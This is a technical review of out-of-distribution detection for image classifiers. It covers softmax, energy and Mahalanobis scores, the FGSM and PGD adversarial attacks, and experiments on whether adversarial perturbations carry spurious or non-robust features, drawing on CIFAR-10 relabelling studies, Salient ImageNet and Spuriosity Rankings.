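# Spurious Features and Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Adversarial Examples

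## Background: detectors, adversarial perturbations and spurious features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from within that distribution are in-distribution (ID). Suppose an image classifier with two classes, waterbird and landbird, receives a photo of a boat. Neither label is right, so a detector running alongside the classifier should flag the photo for a person or a more cautious procedure to handle.

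Most detectors use the classifier's outputs or internal features, so they inherit its faults. If nearly all the waterbird photos in the training set show water, the classifier may treat water as evidence for "waterbird", and the detector can then classify a photo of a boat on a lake as ID. Water is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the class. The bird itself is a core feature. Researchers have tried to find and counter spurious features with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, usually slightly, to alter a model's output in a chosen way.

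### From a classifier's outputs to an OOD score

A neural-network classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

A classifier's softmax probabilities sum to one over the trained classes, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". One class also tends to get most of the probability, because the exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

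They still used this confidence to build a detector. Their OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, max_c p(c | x), and the detector accepts an input as ID when the score reaches a threshold. The score does not need to be accurate as a probability, as long as it is lower for most OOD inputs than for most ID inputs. On the digit classifier, a random digit scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

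Softmax discards some information, since adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. With two classes, the logits (3, 0) and (13, 10) both give a confidence of 0.95. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

For these two inputs the energies are −3.05 and −13.05. Lower energy means more ID-like. Liu and colleagues compare a photo from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes) with a photo of a house number, which is OOD for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not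 by itself fix the overall level of the logits. Whether energy separates ID from OOD inputs therefore has to be tested by experiment.

A third kind of score looks at the layer before the logits. Write h(x) for the list of feature values there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean μ_c of h(x) over the training images of each class, and one covariance matrix V, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

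M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by V⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the normal spread of the data. A feature that varies by 100 among ordinary training images has to change much more than one that varies by 1 before it counts as unusual. Unlike gradients, the distance therefore doesn't depend on the units used for each feature.

### Reading FPR95 and AUROC

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID test inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. If the detector accepts 330 of 1,000 OOD photos at that threshold, its FPR95 is 33%. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly drawn OOD input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

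FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. Liu and colleagues report that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD test sets, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six, a set of texture photos, energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%, because it separated the data better near the FPR95 threshold but worse over the whole ranking.

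Papers also differ in which inputs they treat as the positive class. Liu and colleagues use ID inputs, the convention described above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95 figures are therefore not comparable across the two conventions, though AUROC is the same under both.

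### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to x lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

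x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. To push the input towards a chosen class t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step. In FGSM, the perturbation budget ε caps the change in each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Other attacks cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm), and the most effective small step then follows the gradient itself rather than its sign.

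Tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect on a model's output because an image has so many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an FGSM step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On a photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label assigned by the network GoogLeNet. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, where FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation exactly. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation is the sign pattern of the classifier's weights, but they noted that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

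Deep networks are not linear, and how well the linear account fits them is a matter of dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones. A gradient describes the network only near the point at which one computes it, which is a good reason to take several short steps instead of one long one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

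x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^(t), y)) )

Each round takes a step of size α, and the projection Π then moves the result back inside the budget around the original image. For an ℓ∞ budget, this clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The next round computes the gradient at the new point. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. Based on this empirical pattern, they conjectured but did not prove that attacks using only gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss.

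Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With S for the set of permitted perturbations, the objective is

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step, PGD approximates the inner maximum by perturbing the current batch against the current model, and an ordinary parameter update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The resulting classifier is robust in the sense that perturbations within S change its output less. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate under their strongest attack. The training objective itself does not protect against changes outside S, and swapping a lake for a forest is far outside any such budget.

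### Outlier exposure

Adversarial training perturbs ID images. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds images from outside the trained classes and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them:

E_ID[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_outliers[ −(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′) ]

The left-hand term is the normal classification loss. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction on an outlier x′, which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with miscellaneous web images as the outliers raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8% on test sets not used in training.

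The choice of outliers matters a good deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. Later methods that generate outliers from gradients must avoid the same failure.

### Non-robust features and spurious features

Much of the writing on adversarial examples uses "non-robust" in a technical sense that is easy to confuse with "spurious". The definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, with labels y of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

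E[ min_{δ ∈ S} y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) briefly defines a non-robust feature as one that is useful but not robust. A feature is useful if it predicts the label in the given distribution, and it is not robust if a perturbation of the permitted size can cancel or reverse it. A feature can therefore meet this definition without belonging to the class.

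*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) models an image as the joint product of invariant features, which depend on the label, and environmental features, which depend on the setting. This report calls these core and spurious features, respectively. The definition of a spurious feature does not include a perturbation budget. A spurious OOD input has the spurious feature of a trained class but no core feature, like a photo of empty water shown to a bird classifier. The paper tests such inputs with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

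All four combinations are possible:

| | Robust: a small perturbation cannot reverse it | Non-robust: a small perturbation can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core: part of the class | The outline of a large bird in the foreground | A faint feather texture that really does mark the species |
| Spurious: only accompanies the class | A lake that fills most of the photo | A faint noise pattern from the camera used at the lake |

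How easily a feature can be perturbed is an unreliable sign of whether it is spurious. An attack on a bird classifier may find a faint feather texture first, and discarding that texture because it is easy to perturb would remove genuine evidence about the bird. A lake in the image may withstand every small perturbation and still mislead the classifier when a boat appears on it.

Some adversarial examples may not involve any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one trained network. The paper's test compares the attacked network with others of the same design trained from different random starting values. If a perturbation barely changes the other networks' output, it probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network rather than a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues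 also applied the mild crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to two sets of successful attacks. Ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of examples built not to transfer to other networks returned to the original image's label. The researchers think there is no sharp boundary between bugs and attacks that change real features. They found that bugs made up a large share of successful attacks at small perturbation budgets, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed real features. A gradient from a single network is therefore weak evidence about the data until someone checks it on other networks.

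### A classifier with two features

Even when a perturbation does change real features, its direction depends on the units of measurement. A linear classifier with two inputs is enough to show this:

logit = 1 · bird + 2 · background

The classifier has two inputs, a core feature with weight 1 and a spurious feature with weight 2. In the training data, both are +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A positive logit means "waterbird", and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)).

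| Input | bird | background | Logit | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 3 | waterbird, 0.95 |
| Empty water | 0 | +1 | 2 | waterbird, 0.88 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | landbird, 0.73 |

The classifier labels every training image correctly, but it mislabels a real waterbird on land and is less confident about that bird than about empty water. A detector with a threshold of 0.80 on maximum softmax probability would accept the water and reject the bird. A threshold of 0.90 would reject the water and still accept every training image, but only because every training image in this toy example scores exactly 0.95. Real scores vary, and if more than 5% of ID images score below 0.88, the threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts the empty water.

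The gradient of the logit is the vector of its two weights, (1, 2), so it points mainly toward the background. Under an ℓ2 budget, 80% of the change in the logit comes from the background, so in this case an adversarial direction seems to expose the spurious feature.

If we record the background in units ten times finer, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, its value on water becomes 10 instead of 1. To keep the classifier the same, we reduce the background's weight from 2 to 0.2, since 0.2 · 10 = 2. Every logit and prediction in the table stays the same, so the classifier still labels empty water as a waterbird. But the gradient is now (1, 0.2), so under an ℓ2 budget about 96% of the change in the logit comes from the core feature, the bird.

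The gradient measures sensitivity per unit of perturbation, whereas reliance is how far the output moves when a feature changes as much as it does between real images. Going from water to land lowers the logit by 4 in either system of units, and going from waterbird to landbird lowers it by 2. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) make the same point about scale in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showing that an attacker needs a larger budget to disturb a feature that has been multiplied by a large number. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two Gaussian classes, where vulnerability arises from a mismatch between the attacker's ℓ2 distance and the Mahalanobis distance that the data induce.

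Pixels all come in the same units, but a lake covers thousands of pixels and a beak perhaps fifty, so a per-pixel budget allows a much larger total change to the lake. Inside the network, the units are arbitrary. In a network with ReLU activations, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing any prediction.

### The two claims

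One of the two claims behind the research in the following sections is that adversarial directions expose spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues describe a similar claim, that models are vulnerable to attack because they focus on spurious correlations, as the prevailing view among the few papers that treat both problems together. They consider that view incomplete. To support the claim that adversarial directions expose spurious features, an experiment has to show that the feature an attack changes is not part of the class. It also has to show that the classifier relies on that feature across real images, not just that its output is sensitive to each unit of perturbation.

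The other claim is that using adversarial directions improves OOD detection. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier) shifts training outliers along the energy gradient so that they look more ID-like, then trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. A method like this could work just because harder outliers improve training, without exposing any spurious feature. A lower FPR95 is therefore evidence that adversarial directions expose spurious features only if the gain appears on spurious OOD inputs, such as empty water, and random perturbations of the same size don't produce it.

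## The CIFAR-10 relabelling experiments: do adversarial perturbations carry features?

An adversarial direction can expose a spurious feature only if it corresponds to a feature of the data. It might instead reflect a flaw in one network rather than anything in real images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a new classifier on images whose labels matched only an adversarial perturbation.

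### Training on images with the wrong labels

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to perturb the image so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier on the perturbed, relabelled images, and test it on the original test set with its correct labels.

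The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so spreading the whole budget evenly would change each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photos with the wrong labels, such as a clear photo of a cat labelled "deer".

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a randomly drawn target, so its visible content has almost no correlation with its label. In the fixed version, each image gets the next class on the list as its target, so all cats are labelled "deer" and all dogs "frog". The fixed version is the harder test because the visible content predicts the training labels. A classifier that learned from the visible content would call cats deer and get nearly every test image wrong.

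| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. Results on it are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 merged classes are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

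Ilyas and colleagues also tested the fixed-target classifier against test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. It agreed with the shifted labels on 16.2% of the images and with the correct labels on 43.7%. Every training image labelled "deer" had shown a cat, yet the classifier had learned more from the perturbations than from the cats. The result reversed when the perturbations came from a robust classifier: agreement was 65.5% with the shifted labels and 5.8% with the correct ones. A budget of 0.5 seldom changes a robust classifier's prediction, so these perturbations contained little for the new classifier to learn.

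### What above-chance accuracy proves

The new classifier scored 63.3% on test images that contain no perturbation, so it must have learned a pattern from the perturbations that also occurs in unmodified photos of the target class, including photos that neither network was trained on. A quirk of the first network or a coincidence in the training sample would not help with those photos. In this sense, the perturbations carry features of the data.

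One possible objection is that the perturbations carry faint traces of ordinary visible features, such as a hint of antlers on the cat. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. Their own control is also consistent with some leakage, since random-target perturbations from a robust classifier still gave 25.2% accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed version, because the visible content of each image is much stronger than any trace and favours the wrong answer.

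The new classifier's accuracy does not measure how much the original classifier relies on these features when classifying ordinary images. In the random version, the new classifier had almost nothing else to learn from. PGD had also strengthened the features until the original classifier predicted the target class, so they may be much weaker in ordinary images.

### The robust and non-robust training sets

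Ilyas and colleagues built two further training sets to find out whether changing the data alone could make a classifier robust. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until its features h in the layer before the logits were close to those of x:

min_z ‖h(z) − h(x)‖₂

Ilyas and colleagues then gave the new image z the label of x. When h came from a robust classifier, z looked like the class of x, but when h came from an ordinary classifier, z still looked like the unrelated starting image. They called the resulting datasets robust and non-robust, and trained an ordinary classifier on each.

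| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a classifier that resisted many attacks, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the robust dataset still contains some non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on their own version of the dataset and attacked the network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and most of the successful attacks at that budget changed real features. The network had apparently learned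 non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them.

### Perturbations without usable features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied that whether a perturbation carries features depends on the attack method. For example, if an attacker perturbs a photo of a dog towards the class "plane", following the gradient may make the photo bluer, because planes usually appear against blue sky. The added blue would be a spurious feature in the sense used here, although Nakkiran offers this as a plausible example and doesn't measure it.

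Nakkiran's attack tries to avoid such features. It looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t. The second rewards keeping the correct label y on ten other networks f_i, with the same design but different random starting values. Making the photo bluer would move all the networks towards "plane", so the second term discourages it.

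With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD examples fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and a newly trained network gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. For Nakkiran's examples the rates were 98.6% and 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbations in the training set | Agreement with correct test labels | Agreement with shifted test labels |
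|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The classifiers trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to classify cats as deer, as expected if the perturbations contained nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues found the same with their own non-transferring examples. Test accuracy was 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

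Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result in their published response and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because a network would then remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their account. They had earlier trained five network designs on the fixed-target set, and the designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by the first network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them.

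A weaker part of the answer is Ilyas and colleagues' argument that if PGD added only a little of the target's non-robust features, a classifier trained on the fixed-target set would mostly follow the visible content. Theirs mostly followed the perturbations. So did Nakkiran's in the PGD run with an ℓ2 budget, but in the ℓ∞ run it followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Nakkiran's ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. Which cue a classifier follows seems to depend on the details of the attack.

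Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that equals it on all real data but changes abruptly just outside it. The second function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede in their paper that the definition admits artificial cases of this kind, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one. They reply that a classifier could not have learned to label clean images from such combinations, so their experiments show more than the definition requires.

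Bugs can also arise when the data contain nothing for an attacker to exploit. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier for this task could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The network fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, but a perturbation of only 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. It had been robust after one pass through the data, and Nakkiran suggests that memorising the wrong labels made it vulnerable. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a related case without wrong labels, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was misplaced along most axes, so adversarial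 points existed on the spheres.

In ordinary PGD attacks, the share of bugs falls as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues found that 64.3% of successful attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 moved the average output of four other networks by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Changing real features took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38. This is below the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, which helps explain why their perturbations were so informative. When an OOD method takes very small gradient steps, it is less certain that the steps follow a feature of the data.

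### Other ways of learning from the same images

All the new classifiers above learned from labels, as the attacked classifiers had. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a feature which is really useful should also help a network that learns without labels. They tried three such methods:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image
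- masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise

Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with each learning method, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features. They measured usefulness as that classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy from training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across all the methods, including ordinary supervised training, was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

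These scores come from an uneven comparison. Li and colleagues put no limit on the changes that produced the robust dataset, but restricted those that produced the non-robust dataset to an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. Images in the non-robust dataset therefore still show an unrelated object. A network that learns without labels may represent that object and ignore the faint pattern added to it.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by starting from random noise instead of photos. Networks trained on patterns extracted from a contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy with contrastive training but 18.71% with supervised training. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The divide between training methods is not complete, however. When Li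 and colleagues attacked a classifier through a simplified contrastive objective, its accuracy fell from 78.51% to 33.20%, although the full objective reduced it only to 70.31%.

These results suggest that many non-robust features depend on the training method as well as the data. But checking whether a feature is useful across methods would be a poor way to tell whether it is spurious. A lake that fills half of every waterbird photo is spurious but would probably be useful under all four methods, and a faint feather texture that identifies the species might be useful under only one.

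### Testing whether the features are spurious

The test images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments come from the same distribution as the training images, so a spurious feature predicts their labels just as well as a core feature. If blue sky accompanies planes in both sets, a perturbation that adds blue can teach a classifier to recognise planes, and its test accuracy will not show whether it learned the sky or the wings. The relabelling experiments therefore do not establish whether the features they found would fail under a distribution shift.

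Ilyas and colleagues tested the classifiers on one shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of images for the same ten classes. The random-target classifier scored 55%, down from 63.3% on the original test set, and the fixed-target classifier scored 44%, almost the same as before. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets would predict. This is mild evidence that the features are not specific to the original collection. It has little bearing on associations like the one between sky and planes, because nobody chose the new images to break them.

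Non-robust features did worse under a stronger distribution shift. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images. On clean test images of tissue samples, the classifier trained only on perturbations reached 59.24% balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, compared with 11% for guessing. They then tested the classifiers on images altered by blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. Accuracy fell to slightly above chance on every dataset except a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it stayed high.

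Classifiers trained on the original images also lost much of their accuracy. On the tissue samples, balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained classifier's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the larger fall to reliance on non-robust features. However, blur and compression erase fine detail of any kind, so a fine tissue texture that indicates disease would disappear along with scanner noise. Mouton and colleagues suggest testing on independently collected images, which would preserve genuine signs of disease and could change incidental ones.

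To show that the features are spurious, an experiment would have to change what accompanies the class without changing the class. The Waterbirds dataset would allow this. A researcher could train a classifier on photos in which the background usually matches the bird, perturb each photo towards a randomly chosen label, and train a new classifier on the perturbed photos with those labels. The researcher would then test the new classifier on clean photos of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. If it scored 80% on the matching photos but 20% on the mismatched ones, where guessing gives 50%, the perturbations would mainly have carried background features. If it scored 80% on both, they would have carried features of the bird. Repeating the experiment with attacks on several networks would reduce the influence of any one network's quirks. Testing the new classifier on photos of empty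 water would show whether the same features also make an OOD input look like a trained class.

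## ImageNet: finding spurious features with robust classifiers

The makers of Waterbirds chose its spurious feature, but nobody has a list of what tends to accompany each class in ImageNet. The dataset has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training photos each. Two research groups searched for spurious features inside robust classifiers, where adversarial perturbations produce patterns that people can recognise.

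### Why the perturbations become visible

When a large adversarial perturbation pushes a photo towards a chosen class, an ordinary network usually yields a grainy version of the original photo, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* The result looks like the chosen class if the network was adversarially trained. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input.

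*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) helps explain the difference with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Many weak features each have mean η·y and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, a single one predicts the label correctly only about 52% of the time, but their average is almost always right. Standard training therefore relies on the average and exceeds 99% accuracy. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 against the label reverses the sign of the average, and accuracy falls below 1%.

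Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature alone. It is then 95% accurate, with or without an attack, for any attack budget below 1. To change its prediction, an attacker must move the strong feature from +1 past zero, which is half the distance between the two classes. A change of that size in a photo is likely to be visible. But the strong feature in this model isn't necessarily a core feature, and could instead be a spurious one, such as a lake.

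Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make a similar point with a more general argument. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie within the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the label. Their experiments suggest that robust networks come close to this, although too much robustness spoils the effect. The definition of signal is purely statistical and requires only that the rest of the image be independent of the label once the signal is masked out. Water therefore counts as signal if it usually accompanies waterbirds, so a gradient that looks meaningful may still point to a spurious feature.

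The same contrast appears inside the network. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes changing an image's pixels to raise the activation of one unit in the penultimate layer, the layer before the logits. This mostly produced meaningless patterns in ordinary networks but recognisable ones in robust networks. The recognisable patterns stayed the same for different starting images and also appeared in the test photos that activated the unit most, which suggests that they were not just artefacts of the optimisation.

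The relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that invisible perturbations can carry features. With a robust network, a person can judge by looking at a perturbation whether its feature is core or spurious, which was not possible in those experiments.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, turned this into a procedure for labelling features:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Its penultimate layer has 2,048 units.
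2. For each class, multiply each unit's average activation, over the training images that the network assigns to the class, by the unit's weight in the class's logit. Keep the five units with the largest products.
3. For each of these units, find the five images that activate it most, and make heatmaps of the regions responsible.
4. Change the pixels of those images to raise the unit's activation further. This is the feature attack.
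5. Show all of this to five crowd workers, who decide whether the feature is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose one of the last two, the feature counts as spurious for that class.

The feature attack helps when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one photo, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack strengthened the wires. Step 2 picks units by their contribution to the prediction rather than their association with errors, because a classifier can label every photo correctly and still rely on the background.

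Singla and Feizi examined 232 classes, chosen mainly from those with the highest and lowest accuracy. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, and 93 classes (40%) had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth units than among the first three, so examining more units per class would probably find more.

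These labels describe a robust network. To find out whether ordinary networks use the same features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photos of the class that activated each unit most and added random noise z to them, weighted by the heatmap m:

x + σ (z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the noise falls mainly on the feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the "drake" photos correctly. With σ = 0.25, noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

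Averaged over classes, noise on spurious regions and noise on core regions did similar damage to all four ordinary networks tested. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two. The test is indirect because noise can disturb a network in ways that have little to do with losing the feature. The test also leaves the bird in the photo, so it cannot show whether water alone would be enough for a network to predict "drake".

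### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and replaced the noise with a comparison between unaltered photos. Of 5,000 features, 630 (13%) were spurious, spread over 357 classes. The spuriosity of an image x for class c is the average activation of the class's spurious units, after standardising each unit:

spuriosity(x, c) = (1/|S(c)|) Σ_{i ∈ S(c)} (r_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

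Here S(c) is the set of spurious units for class c, r_i(x) is the activation of unit i, and μ_ic and σ_ic are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Images of otters in water rank high, and images of otters on land rank low.

The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten validation photos of each class with the most spurious content minus its accuracy on the ten with the least. All 89 networks had a positive gap on average, mostly between 10 and 30 points. Some of this may have other causes, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose. The gap was negative in 15.7% of classes. For car wheels it was -54.2 points, because the photos with the most spurious content often show a whole car, which has ImageNet classes of its own.

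The rankings can also help reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training photos from each of the 357 classes. This cut the gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen photos from the same classes did not close the gap.

They also did not need to train a new robust network for every dataset. Fitting one linear layer on the ImageNet network's fixed features was enough to find units that respond to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which is a useful check because the spurious feature in that dataset is already known.

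### Principal components and photos without the object

For an OOD detector, the important cases are images without the class object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it alone makes a classifier predict the class, as when a classifier labels a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

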